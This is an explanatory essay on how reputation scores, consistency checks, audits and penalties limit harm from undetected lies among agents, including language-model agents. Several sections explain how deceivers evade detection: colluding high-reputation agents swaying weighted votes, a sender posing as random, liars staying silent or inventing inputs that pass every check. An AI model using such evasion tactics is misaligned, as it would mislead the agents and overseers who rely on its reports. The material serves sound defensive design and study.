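# How reputation scores and consistency checks limit the harm from undetected lies among agents

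## What reputation scores and consistency checks do, and why some lies escape them

A reputation system collects feedback on agents' past behavior and turns it into ratings that strangers can consult before dealing with them. According to Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), auction sites such as eBay ran the first ones on the web, for human buyers and sellers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists registries and marketplaces that now hold feedback on software agents built on language models. The problem has stayed much the same. One party has to act on a claim it cannot fully verify, another may profit if the claim is false, and going to court often costs more than the deal is worth.

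The *reporter* is the agent that makes a claim, and the *receiver* is the agent that decides whether to act on it. If the receiver acts, the outcome may or may not support the report. A *reputation score* is a number computed from an agent's record and used to predict its honesty or reliability. A *consistency check* tests whether a report fits other reports, the reporter's own statements or actions, or later outcomes. The receiver uses both to make a *trust decision*, which covers whether to act on the report, how much weight to give it and how much to risk on it. The checks supply the entries in the record and the score combines them, so a lie that the checks miss does not count against the reporter in the score.

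Suppose a buyer agent reads a report before each purchase. It gains 1 from a good item and loses 4 from a bad one, and half of all items are good. Buying without a report would earn it 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 per item on average, so it would do better to buy nothing. With a perfectly honest reporter, it buys only the good items and earns an average of 0.5 per item on offer. If the reporter calls every good item good but also calls a fraction *q* of the bad ones good, a buyer that follows the reports earns an average of 0.5 − 2*q* per item on offer, which reaches zero at *q* = 1/4. Equivalently, buying is worthwhile only if the item has more than a 0.8 chance of being good. The buyer can therefore tolerate some lying, provided it knows roughly how much there is. Its *exposure*, the most it can lose by acting on one report, is 4.

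### The beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail's score estimates the chance the buyer needs. For a reporter with *s* good and *f* bad outcomes on record,

$$\text{score} = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The formula comes from treating each outcome as a draw with some unknown, fixed chance of being good. Before any evidence, every value of that chance is treated as equally likely. After *s* good and *f* bad outcomes, the chance has a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, and the score is the mean of that distribution. A newcomer starts at 0.5. Seven good outcomes and one bad give 8/10 = 0.8, the score at which our buyer breaks even. The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One good outcome in two and a hundred in two hundred both give 0.5, though the second distribution is far narrower.

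Jøsang and Ismail combine feedback from several sources by adding up the counts, assuming that the sources are independent and that no piece of feedback is counted twice. They also offer ways to give less weight to feedback from raters with poor reputations and to feedback as it ages. These adjustments change how much each entry counts but can't correct a false one.

When the entries are roughly right, others can quickly learn an agent's type from its score. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model to eBay's administrative data and found that after 25 transactions buyers would predict a seller's type correctly with more than 95 percent probability, even though the ratings were biased. This is encouraging for telling good sellers from bad ones, but less so for detecting an agent that chooses when to lie, because it has no steady type to learn.

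An *undetected lie* is a knowingly false report that no check flagged, though a better or luckier check might have. The buyer bears the loss of 4 even if no one traces it to the reporter, perhaps because the item fails months later or the buyer blames bad luck. If the scheme counts every unflagged report as a good outcome, the lie also adds 1 to *s*, which raises the liar's score. Suppose the one bad outcome in the record of seven good and one bad was a lie. The score is 0.8 if the check catches it and 0.9 if the check misses it.

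A longer record doesn't fix this. Suppose the buyer acts on 100 reports of "good", 30 of them lies, and its checks catch 10 of the 30. An accurate record would give a score of 71/102, or about 0.70. The actual record counts the 20 uncaught lies as true and gives 91/102, or about 0.89. At that score the buyer expects to gain 0.46 per purchase, but it actually loses 0.5, from 70 gains of 1 and 30 losses of 4. With more reports at the same rates, the score settles at 0.9 instead of 0.7. In general it tends to 1 − *ℓd*, where *ℓ* is the share of lies and *d* is the *detection probability*, the chance that a given lie is caught. A scheme can instead record only the reports that someone has checked. An unchecked lie then doesn't change the score, which is better, but the record grows more slowly.

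### Why lies go uncaught

Some lies escape because nobody checks, or because somebody checks and doesn't report the result. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, cite a finding that eBay traders left feedback in more than half of transactions, which could still leave many with none. The missing feedback may not be random, either. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* warns that traders may be more willing to report one kind of outcome than another, and that this can severely distort the public record. In the buyer's market, suppose that a reporter's recommendations are right 70 percent of the time, and that buyers post 80 percent of the good outcomes and 40 percent of the bad. The posted record is then about 82 percent good, so a reporter whose recommendations lose money appears to be above the break-even line, even though nobody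 has posted a false rating.

Noise is harder to deal with, because looking more closely at the single case may not help. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, describes a community whose members get occasional chances to do one another favours. A favour costs Alice 1 and brings Bob slightly more than 1 on average, but the actual benefit is either zero or some large amount. When Alice says that she did a favour and Bob says that he got nothing from it, three histories look the same to most of the community:

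- Alice did the favour and by chance it came to nothing.
- Alice never did it and claims that she did.
- Bob received the benefit and denies it.

The evidence comes in slowly, as an example of our own shows. Suppose a favour is worth 12 when it works and works one time in ten, for an average of 1.2. Bob would need to see 29 failures in a row before the chance of an honest Alice producing such a run fell below 5 percent. In a large community, few pairs ever meet 29 times. Bob could pool his experience with others, but he would then depend on their reports, and any of them might be falsely denying a favour.

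Other lies contradict nothing that other agents know. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* gives the example of a storage node that reports it is out of disk space. A detector that has access only to messages can't refute this, because it can't check the actual state of the disks. The same is true of any report about something only the reporter observed, as long as the reporter doesn't contradict itself. In the extreme case the lie is *undetectable*, meaning that the checker's evidence has the same probabilities as it would under honest reporting. The next section turns this definition into a formal test.

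Sometimes the reports that should expose a lie come from other liars. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings because they had rated one another favourably and made some honest sales first. The buyer, not the rating system, stopped the sale after growing suspicious just before paying.

Zhang and colleagues study a version of this among language-model agents that answer the same question and then vote with weights based on their reputations. In their example, seven of ten agents give the correct centre of a circle and three agents with high reputations agree on a wrong one. The wrong answer wins if the three have more total weight than the seven. If the three each have a score of 0.9, the others would have to average below about 0.39, so the attack needs quite a lopsided history. The larger difficulty is how agents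 earn their reputations. Zhang and colleagues point out that a debate can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable, so outcomes alone don't separate honest agents from hostile ones. Their implementation of the beta score has no correct answer to check against, so it uses an estimate of each answer's quality as feedback. An answer rated 0.7 adds 0.7 to the good count and 0.3 to the bad. A wrong answer that looks good enough therefore raises the score of the agent that gave it.

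Finally, a check may catch the lie too late, when the attacker may no longer need its reputation. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, simulated 400 users who pass on news of an attacker through a social network. Each user refuses to deal once the cheats it has heard of exceed the honest deals by more than four. If news travelled instantly, an attacker that only cheated would get away with five cheats in total. With slow news, it can cheat each user five times, up to a total of 2,000. In the simulations, the number of successful cheats rose towards that maximum as the attacker acted faster, and rose most steeply where its rate of action matched the rate at which the whole network exchanged news.

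### Deterrence, harm bounds and eventual detection

No scheme catches every lie, so the theory offers different, weaker guarantees, and a proof of one is easy to mistake for a proof of another.

A *deterrence guarantee* is a proof that a self-interested agent gains nothing by lying. In the mechanism of Jurca and Faltings, for example, a client pays a provider, who may or may not make an effort. The service sometimes fails even when the provider makes an effort, but the provider can always see that it has failed. He can then admit the failure and refund the client, or claim that the service succeeded. If he claims success and the client files a complaint, one of them must be lying. The mechanism can't identify the liar, so it sanctions both. The negative report harms the provider, and the client pays a small fine.

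Jurca and Faltings use pizza delivery as an example. An order brings in 1, a prompt courier costs 0.8, and 99 percent of prompt orders arrive hot, so an honest provider makes 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19 per order on average. The provider is most tempted to lie when a pizza arrives cold even though the courier was prompt. He has already spent the 0.8, and he keeps the 1 if he stays silent but nothing if he gives a refund. In the equilibrium they construct, a client who gets a cold pizza passed off as a hot one never orders from him again. Honesty is then more profitable if the present value of her future orders is more than that of 1/0.19, or about 5.3, orders, which requires the provider to value her next order at more than about 84 percent of the current one.

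So deterrence requires agents that respond to profit, future earnings large enough that losing them matters, and a victim who can recognise the cheating. Even then, the proof shows only that honesty is one possible equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing alone. In other equilibria, clients with poor alternatives tolerate occasional cheating because complaining costs them a fine. Jurca and Faltings prove that clients never complain in any equilibrium where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. A record without complaints can therefore mean either that the service was honest or that clients tolerated cheating. Jurca and Faltings also prove an upper limit on the share of false reports, which depends on how good the client's alternatives are and how much it costs her to become known as someone who always complains truthfully. The deterrence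 argument doesn't cover buyers who want to ruin a provider, and the paper offers only first approximations of the damage they can do.

A *harm bound* is a proven upper limit on the loss lies can cause, whatever the liars want and whether or not anyone catches them. Our buyer can get a crude bound by acting on any one reporter's word at most ten times, which limits the loss from that reporter to 40. A liar with five accounts could still cause a loss of 200, so the limit holds for each liar only if identities can be verified. Christiano proves a much subtler bound for the favour game, using a protocol that a later section explains. His proof also assumes verifiable identities, along with public broadcasts and a shared source of random numbers. It bounds *regret*, here the gap between what the honest members earned and what they would have earned by dealing always and only with each other. If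 each member has about *k* interactions and no single payoff exceeds ρ in size, each dishonest member adds regret of order ρ*k*^(2/3). This grows more slowly than *k*, so the regret per interaction shrinks as *k* increases.

Christiano also shows that for every protocol there are circumstances in which the honest members together lose at least on the order of ρ√*k* per dishonest member, just gathering enough information to identify the dishonest members statistically. For *k* = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the two results put the loss per dishonest member between about 32ρ and 100ρ. A harm bound therefore still allows some loss, and the liars may well end up better off. Christiano also states that his protocol gives honest members no proven incentive to follow it.

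*Eventual detection* is a guarantee that misbehaviour will be discovered and that the evidence will identify the agent responsible, whom the others can then exclude. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that does this for networks of computers. The system keeps a secure record of the messages each machine sends and receives, and compares the machine's behaviour with that of a reference implementation. Any fault whose effects reach a correct machine is eventually detected, with irrefutable proof of who was responsible, and a correct machine can always defend itself against a false accusation. The machines must sign their messages, and correct machines must behave deterministically (the same inputs always produce the same outputs). Each machine must also be checked periodically by some other machine that is correct.

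The guarantee of eventual detection doesn't limit losses before detection, so a fast cheat can exploit the delay. The guarantee also covers only conduct that an observer can compare with a rule, and no rule determines what an honest reporter privately observes. Suppose the buyer's reporter must sign both its inspection log and its report. Comparing the two will expose the reporter if it writes "cracked" in the log and "good" in the report, but not if it also lies in the log by writing "sound".

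## Finding out which lies a consistency check cannot catch

A designer can work out in advance which lies, like the false entry in the inspection log, a check will miss:

1. Write down everything the checker observes, including the reports themselves.
2. Work out the probability of each possible observation when the reporter is honest.
3. Look for every rule of false reporting that leaves those probabilities unchanged.

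Any rule that passes the third step is an undetectable lie. The procedure tests rules rather than single reports because a single false "good" looks exactly like a true one, and only habitual lying can change the observed frequencies.

In symbols, let *x* be what the reporter privately observes and *p*(*x*) its probability. The reporter's rule σ(*r* | *x*) gives the chance that it reports *r* after observing *x*, and *Q*(*e* | *x*) is the chance that the checker then sees outside evidence *e*, such as a later breakdown. An honest reporter always reports *r* = *x*. A false rule is undetectable if, for every report *r* and every piece of evidence *e*,

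$$\sum_x p(x)\,\sigma(r\mid x)\,Q(e\mid x) \;=\; p(r)\,Q(e\mid r).$$

The left side is how often the checker sees *r* and *e* together under the false rule, and the right side is how often it would if the agent were honest.

Half the items in our buyer's market are good. Suppose the reporter calls a fraction *a* of the good items bad and a fraction *b* of the bad items good. A checker that sees only the reports expects half of them to be "good", and half will be whenever *a* = *b*. The check therefore misses any amount of mislabeling that is equal in both directions. When *a* = *b*, a buyer that follows the reports earns 0.5 − 2.5*a* per item on offer, which is negative once *a* exceeds 0.2.

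Suppose the checker also learns which items break down within a month, and that 10 percent of good items and 30 percent of bad ones do. Among items that the reporter called good, the breakdown rate is 0.1 + 0.2*a*, where *a* is the share that are actually bad. The rate is 10 percent only if *a* = 0, so every lie can now be detected, but detection may still take a long time. At *a* = 0.2 the rate is 14 percent, and it takes about 225 purchases for the difference from 10 percent to reach two standard errors.

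The same reasoning applies to more than two grades. Add a "fair" grade with a breakdown rate of 20 percent, and suppose that the checker knows how common each grade is. Items reported as good must break down 10 percent of the time, which is impossible if any fair or bad items are among them. There must also be as many of them as there are good items, so every good item must be reported as good. Similarly, because bad items break down most often, the items reported as bad must be exactly the bad ones, which leaves only the fair items to be reported as fair. In general, if the checker knows the honest frequencies and the reporter can't influence the outside evidence, the only undetectable lies are those that swap labels between observations that produce identical evidence.

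Both conditions matter. If the checker doesn't know how common each grade is, the reporter can take equal numbers of good and bad items and call them all fair, and together they break down 20 percent of the time, just as fair items should. (The definition returns in the section on audits and penalties, where a theorem links what a check can detect to what a penalty can deter.)

### Quotas

A checker with no outside evidence can still limit how many times a reporter says "good". Suppose our reporter must label 10 good and 10 bad items and say "good" exactly ten times. There are 184,756 ways to do this, and only one is true. All of them contain ten "good" reports, so the checker cannot detect any of the false ones. In the worst case, the reporter recommends the ten bad items and the buyer loses 40.

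The quota does force the reporter to give up a "good" label for a good item each time it calls a bad item good. Whether it gains from this swap depends on what it earns from each sale. A seller with a commission of 1 on every item would recommend everything if it could, but under the quota it makes ten sales whatever it says, so it gains nothing by swapping labels. A seller that earns 1 on each good item and 3 on each bad item it wants to clear gains 2 from each swap, so it will recommend all the bad items.

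Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) identifies a broad class of group decisions in which people gain nothing by swapping. In its first example, two people repeatedly choose between options *a* and *b*. Each person's value, the amount by which they prefer *b*, is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The aim is to pick the option with the higher total value, tossing a coin for ties. A person with a value of 1 would claim 2 if asked about a single decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore link many such decisions and require each person to announce each value on exactly a quarter of them.

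If the other person's announcements have the right frequencies, announcing 2 wins option *b* with probability 0.875 and announcing 1 wins it with probability 0.625. For two decisions that are really worth 1 and 2, honest announcements earn an expected 1 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.875 = 2.375, while swapped ones earn 2.125. Claiming 2 on both would earn 2.625, but the quota forbids it.

Their general argument requires a target rule that is *ex ante Pareto efficient*, which means that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. A swap leaves the frequencies of all announcements unchanged, so everyone else does as well as before. If the swap also helped the liar, a rule with the swap built in would benefit the liar and harm nobody, so the target rule wouldn't be efficient. Jackson and Sonnenschein also show that a person who stays as truthful as the quota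 allows gets close to the target payoff on average, whatever the others do.

The argument assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions, and that nobody's payoff depends on what another person privately knows. The second assumption fails for our buyer. If the seller swaps a good item for a bad one, the buyer loses 5 and the seller may well profit, so the seller can gain from the swap even when the target rule is efficient. An undetectable swap harms nobody else in a vote over preferences, but it can cause a serious loss in a market for information about quality.

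Quotas also force honest agents to lie. Suppose a quota requires a reporter to label exactly ten of 20 items good, and each item is good with probability one half. Exactly ten are good only about 18 percent of the time, so an honest reporter must mislabel 1.8 items on average, or 9 percent. With 2,000 items and a quota of 1,000, the average is about 18, or 0.9 percent. This matches Jackson and Sonnenschein's result that the share of forced lies is of order 1/√*K* for *K* linked decisions. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) had to loosen a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of lies still approaches zero as *K* grows. Anyone who combines a quota with spot checks should therefore expect some false labels from honest reporters.

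### Reports that fit together

The checker can ask several questions about one item and compare the answers, instead of counting reports. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is false. If they don't, all of them may still be false, because consistency only requires that they could all be true together. For example, a reporter with a cracked pump can answer every question as if the pump were sound, saying that the casing is whole, that the pump passed its pressure test and that it needs no repair.

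The same goes for probabilities, which are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose that a scanner raises an alarm for 90 percent of bad items and 10 percent of good ones. A reporter claims that an item has a 0.1 chance of being bad before the scan and a 0.5 chance after an alarm. These numbers fit Bayes' rule, since 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the true chance before the scan is 0.5, the true chance after an alarm is 0.9, and those numbers also fit. A buyer that believes the first pair and skips the scan expects to earn 0.5 per purchase but loses 1.5 on average.

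The alarms would help here, because they should sound for 18 percent of the items if the reporter's claim is right and for 50 percent if the true chance is one half. A coherence check is still useful when a liar can't foresee the questions or has to keep its story consistent with others' stories, but it won't catch a liar that prepares one complete false story.

### Agreement among receivers

A reporter can also tell different receivers different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when honest receivers can still settle on one value. They required that all honest receivers end up with the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this is the value it sent. When agents can misquote one another, a protocol can guarantee both requirements against any *f* liars only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 agents, counting the sender.

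A consistency check among three agents can't protect against even one liar. Suppose receiver B hears "good" from the sender, but receiver C claims the sender told it "bad". B can't tell whether C is misquoting an honest sender or the sender told them different things. Since the sender may be honest, B has to accept "good". But if the sender is the liar, C has to accept "bad" for the same reason, so the two honest receivers disagree.

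Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. Each receiver tells the other two what it heard from the sender, and all three take the majority. If the sender says "good" to B and C and "bad" to D, each receiver has two "good"s and one "bad", so they agree on "good". If the sender is honest and one receiver lies, most of the reports that each of the other two has are still true. More liars require more rounds of relaying, and the method assumes that messages arrive on time and that receivers know who sent each one.

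The protocol cannot detect the lie when the sender tells all three receivers that a bad item is good, because their evidence is the same as if an honest sender had a good item. The receivers relay the same message and agree at once, which meets the first requirement. The second doesn't apply because the sender is dishonest. A hundred agents can reach agreement despite 33 liars, but a single sender can still get all the honest ones to agree on a value it made up.

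### Signed logs

Signatures prevent receivers from misquoting the sender. If B holds a signed "good" and C holds a signed "bad" for the same inspection, the two messages prove that the sender lied to one of them, and anyone can verify the proof. PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues' system from the previous section, extends this check from single messages to a machine's whole history.

Each entry in a PeerReview log carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash. A machine signs its latest hash and sends it with its messages, which commits the machine to everything in the log up to that point. If the machine later alters an old entry, or keeps one log to show B and another to show C, its signed hashes no longer all belong to a single chain, and the mismatch proves that it misbehaved. Other machines collect the signed hashes, fetch the log and replay its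 recorded inputs on the reference implementation.

The replay doesn't check whether the recorded inputs are true. It therefore misses a lie exactly when the machine runs the correct program on made-up inputs that don't contradict messages other machines hold. The invented inspection result gets through for this reason. To catch it, the checker needs evidence that depends on the item itself, perhaps from a second inspector or from a sensor that signs its own readings. The designer then has to decide whether to trust that inspector or sensor.

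### Neighbours who repeat the calculation

When no one keeps a central record, agents can check their neighbours' work. *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, 2023) presents such a check for a network of *N* machines, or nodes, that compute the average of their starting values. In each round, a node with *D* neighbours keeps a share 1 − *D*/*N* of its own value and adds 1/*N* of each neighbour's. If the network is connected and every node is honest, repeating this brings every node's value to the average.

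Each node also broadcasts a running total of its past values, which reaches its neighbours and their neighbours. A node therefore hears the same inputs as the neighbour it is checking and can recompute the neighbour's update. If the result differs, it ignores the neighbour from then on and removes the neighbour's past influence from its own value. It doesn't have to check every round, because honest updates satisfy an identity at all times:

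$$x_j[k]-x_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sigma_i[k]-\frac{D}{N}\,\sigma_j[k].$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub>[*k*] is node *j*'s value at round *k*, *x*<sub>j</sub> is its starting value, and σ<sub>i</sub>[*k*] is node *i*'s running total. The sum runs over the *D* neighbours that node *j* currently trusts. A node's value changes by what it has taken in minus what it has passed on. A false update between two checks breaks this balance, so a neighbour can detect it at the next check.

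Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García prove that the honest nodes reach the exact average of their own starting values once they correctly identify the liars among their neighbours. In one simulation, five nodes start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the fifth maliciously adds random amounts to its value. The other four reach their average of 2.5 after about 30 rounds, even though they judge one another at random for the first 20. After that, the simulation gives them the correct verdicts, so it tests only how well they undo a liar's influence once they know who is lying.

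Checking the identity cannot catch a false starting value, because the identity only relates later values to that starting value. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García count a node as malicious only if it updates incorrectly, and otherwise include its starting value in the average. If the fifth node starts by claiming 105 instead of 5 and then follows the rules, all five nodes converge on 23 instead of 3, and every check passes.

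The proof for the neighbour check also assumes that no two liars are neighbours. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García show why this matters with an example of six nodes in a line, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>6</sub>, where *v*<sub>5</sub> and *v*<sub>6</sub> are liars. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose every node holds 10 and *v*<sub>6</sub> starts broadcasting as if it held 70.

- Node *v*<sub>5</sub> applies the correct formula to the false input and gets (4/6) × 10 + 10/6 + 70/6 = 20.
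- Node *v*<sub>4</sub> hears the broadcasts of *v*<sub>6</sub>, repeats the calculation, also gets 20 and finds nothing wrong.
- In the next round *v*<sub>4</sub> moves to (4/6) × 10 + 10/6 + 20/6, or about 11.7, and the false value has entered the honest part of the line.

If *v*<sub>6</sub> keeps broadcasting 70, all the others will eventually drift to 70. Node *v*<sub>4</sub> has to allow that *v*<sub>6</sub> might be honest, because it knows the network only two steps out, and *v*<sub>6</sub> could have another neighbour further along that is sending it high values. Only *v*<sub>5</sub> is close enough to see that *v*<sub>6</sub> should still hold 10. An honest *v*<sub>5</sub> would cut *v*<sub>6</sub> off at once, but here *v*<sub>5</sub> is dishonest, and to keep the lie hidden it only has to do its own calculations correctly and say nothing. Deception by silence comes up again later,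 in tests of language-model agents.

So the liars' positions matter as well as their number. If two liars are placed at random on this line of six, they are neighbours one time in three, and a party that controls several nodes is unlikely to place them at random. A designer who can verify who owns each node could require neighbouring nodes to have different owners.

A lone liar can also declare an honest neighbour untrustworthy and then calculate correctly without it. The neighbour knows that the accusation is false, but the other nodes can't tell which of the two is lying. The link between them is lost, though both stay in the network, so the liar can slow the calculation down but can't falsify it.

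### Tests for unusual behaviour

Sometimes an agent has no calculation to repeat and can only check whether its partner is behaving as such partners normally do. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) equip simulated agents with this kind of check against a more sophisticated opponent. The opponent can predict how its victim will interpret every move, but the victim can't model the opponent. Alon and colleagues wanted the victim to notice that something was wrong even if it couldn't work out what.

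Their main game is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or is a simple self-interested agent that wants to keep at least 0.1 or 0.5. The receiver gains by refusing low offers from a self-interested sender, because the sender then raises them. Refusing has no effect on a random sender's later offers, so the best policy with that sender is to accept everything.

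The deceiver exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and then drops to low ones. The receiver, updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, becomes convinced that the sender is random. The low offers never change its mind, because a random sender is as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other sequence of twelve, each with probability (1/11)<sup>12</sup>. According to Alon and colleagues, the deceiver keeps 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expects it to, depending on the deceiver's threshold.

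The remedy is to test features of the whole sequence. In every round the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each kind of sender it knows about and runs two tests:

- It compresses the actual offers with the file-compression program gzip and checks whether they shrink about as much as the simulated ones. Repetitive offers shrink too much.
- It checks whether its own total earnings fall within the normal range of the simulated totals.

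For the rest of the game, the receiver rules out any kind of sender that fails either test. Once it has ruled out every kind, it concludes that it is facing something it has no model of and refuses all further offers. This leaves both sides worse off, but the threat works because the deceiver can foresee the refusal.

The threat restrained the deceivers. With one combination of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. A deceiver with the 0.1 threshold kept posing as random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total up. When this stopped being profitable, it set off the alarm. At the best settings, the receiver earned about 0.2 per round against this deceiver, twice the 0.1 that Alon and colleagues take as the payoff of a duped receiver. A deceiver with the 0.5 threshold set off the alarm quickly at most settings.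 The receiver then averaged less than 0.1, though the deceiver also lost a lot.

The main drawback of these tests was false alarms. At a strict setting, the receiver accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulations, so a random sender would fail about 60 percent of the time in each round. The receiver repeats the test every round and never forgives a failure, and Alon and colleagues found that at strict settings it wrongly ended the game with a random sender almost every time. Even loose settings cut its average earnings from a random sender from about 0.5 to about 0.4. Losing 0.1 with every random sender cancels a gain of 0.1 with every deceiver of the 0.1 type, so the tests would benefit the receiver only if at least half the senders were deceivers. These figures leave out anyone deterred from lying by the threat of the test, and counting them could shift the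 result in the tests' favor.

Alon and colleagues also tried a zero-sum game in which the players learn their payoffs only at the end, so the receiver of the misleading signals can't use the earnings test. One player bluffs about which of two payoff tables applies, and a more sophisticated opponent sees through the bluff and exploits it. When the bluffer can test whether its opponent's moves are typical, it notices that they aren't and switches to the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, which in this game means playing honestly. Both players then earn zero.

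Where it is available, the earnings test has an advantage over the compression test. A lie that leaves the probabilities of the receiver's payoffs the same as under honesty also leaves its average payoff unchanged. So, given enough data, a receiver that sees its own payoffs and knows what it would have earned under honesty can detect any lie that lowers its average payoff. Alon and colleagues concede that a good enough imitator will go undetected, but in their game a sender that perfectly imitated a random sender would have to be equally generous.

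An imperfect imitator can exploit the test's tolerance. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, and to less than about 4.6 one time in ten. If the receiver accepts any total above this 10th percentile, a deceiver with suitably varied offers can hold it to about 4.6 in every game, a loss of roughly 1.4. Raising the limit to the 30th percentile reduces the loss to about 0.6 but brings back the false alarms. Neither limit protects the final offer, because the receiver has no rounds left in which to retaliate. The deceiver is much easier to spot over several games. Ten games at 4.6 add up to 46, about four standard deviations below a random sender's average of 60, but the receiver can add the games up only if the deceiver uses the same name each time.

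## Setting audits and penalties so that lying does not pay

Even when a lie leaves evidence, somebody has to look for it, and the liar has to lose enough when they find it. Suppose a false report earns the reporter *V* if no check catches it. If a check does catch it, the reporter loses the gain and pays a penalty *L*. With detection probability *p*, a lie earns (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average. If an honest report would have earned nothing, honesty is at least as profitable when

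$$p(V+L)\ge V.$$

With *V* = 10 and *L* = 90, the chance of catching a lie, *p*, must be at least 10/100, or 0.1. This chance is usually lower than the chance of auditing the lie. If audits detect only half the lies they examine, they must cover at least 20 percent of reports.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies this condition to language-model agents that back their proposals with short explanations and machine-checkable claims. It also counts the tokens and delay needed to produce an explanation. If producing a false explanation lowers an agent's payoff by 2 more than producing an honest one, lying is less attractive, and the paper's payoffs imply that *p* need only be 0.08. (The printed condition swaps these two terms and would give 0.12.) In the experiment, a trader agent proposes trades to a risk manager agent, which audits some of them. The paper reports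 few bad approvals across the audit intensities tested. However, the risk manager also rejected most borderline proposals that came without checkable claims, so it's hard to say how much the threat of an audit contributed.

Audits may also penalize honest reporters by mistake. If this happens with probability *f*, honesty is at least as profitable as lying when (*p* − *f*)*L* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*. With *V* = 10 and *p* = 0.1 as before, and *f* = 0.02, the penalty has to rise from 90 to 112.5. An honest reporter then loses 2.25 per report on average, which may make it leave. When *f* reaches *p*, no penalty can deter lying, because honest reporters are penalized as often as liars.

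The penalty also cannot exceed what the scheme can collect. If the reporter has deposited only 40 and the scheme has no other way to penalize it, *p* must be at least 10/50, or 0.2, even without false alarms.

### When the penalty is lost business

Many schemes can't fine anyone and can only stop dealing with a liar. Suppose an honest reporter earns *v* in every round and values income in the next round at a fraction δ of the same income now. Expulsion costs it δ*v* + δ²*v* + …, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). Suppose also that a lie brings in an extra *g*, which the reporter keeps even if a check catches it. The threat of expulsion deters the lie when

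$$g\le \frac{p\,\delta v}{1-\delta}.$$

With *g* = 2, *v* = 1 and δ = 0.95, the future is worth 19, so *p* must be at least 2/19, or about 0.105.

The same threshold applies to a reporter that plans to lie in every round. It earns *v* + *g* per round until a check catches it, for a total of (*v* + *g*)/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)). Comparing this with the honest total of *v*/(1 − δ) and simplifying gives the condition above.

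The required *p* rises as δ falls. At δ = 0.8 the future is worth only 4 and *p* has to be 0.5. Below δ = 2/3, even certain detection isn't enough. An agent that is about to leave the market has almost no future income to lose, so agents that build up trust and then cheat are covered separately later. Milder punishments also require a higher *p*. With a suspension of 20 rounds at δ = 0.95, the reporter loses about 12.2 instead of 19, so *p* has to be about 0.164.

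Some reporters will lie anyway, because they miscalculate or because they want to do damage. If such a reporter lies in every round, the chance that at least *n* lies get through before the first catch is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding this up over *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number that get through:

$$\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At *p* = 0.1, these liars get away with nine lies on average, and about 12 percent of them get away with 20 or more. Our buyer loses 4 on each lie it acts on, so it loses 36 on nine lies.

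Raising the penalty doesn't reduce the number of lies an undeterred reporter gets away with before being caught. With *V* = 10 and *L* = 990, a detection probability of 0.01 deters a self-interested reporter, so audits can be rare. But an undeterred reporter then gets away with 99 lies on average. A designer who relies on rare audits and huge penalties therefore also needs a cap on exposure, which a later section covers.

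### Which lies a penalty can deter

A penalty can depend only on what the checker sees, so an agent faces the same average penalty whether it tells an undetectable lie or the truth. An undetectable lie that would be profitable without penalties is therefore still profitable with them, however large they are.

A lie that does change the evidence can be deterred even if nobody can prove it. In the buyer's market, where 10 percent of good items and 30 percent of bad ones break down, suppose a seller earns a commission of 1 on every sale and pays a fine of 5 whenever an item it called good breaks down. Recommending a good item then earns the seller 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, and recommending a bad one earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the seller does better by being honest. No single breakdown proves that the seller lied, and the seller pays the fine on one in ten of its honest recommendations.

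A fine alone can fail when the seller gains much more from lying. If the seller earns 5 by recommending a bad item and 1 by recommending a good one, and bad items break down 30% of the time and good ones 10%, a fine on breakdowns must exceed 16.7 to deter the lie. But a fine that large would make the seller lose money by recommending good items. Adding a bonus for every "good" report solves the problem. With a bonus of 3 and a fine of 30, the seller earns an average of 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 on a good item and 5 + 3 − 9 = −1 on a bad one. If good and bad items broke down equally often, no combination of bonus and fine would work, because the expected fine would be the same for both.

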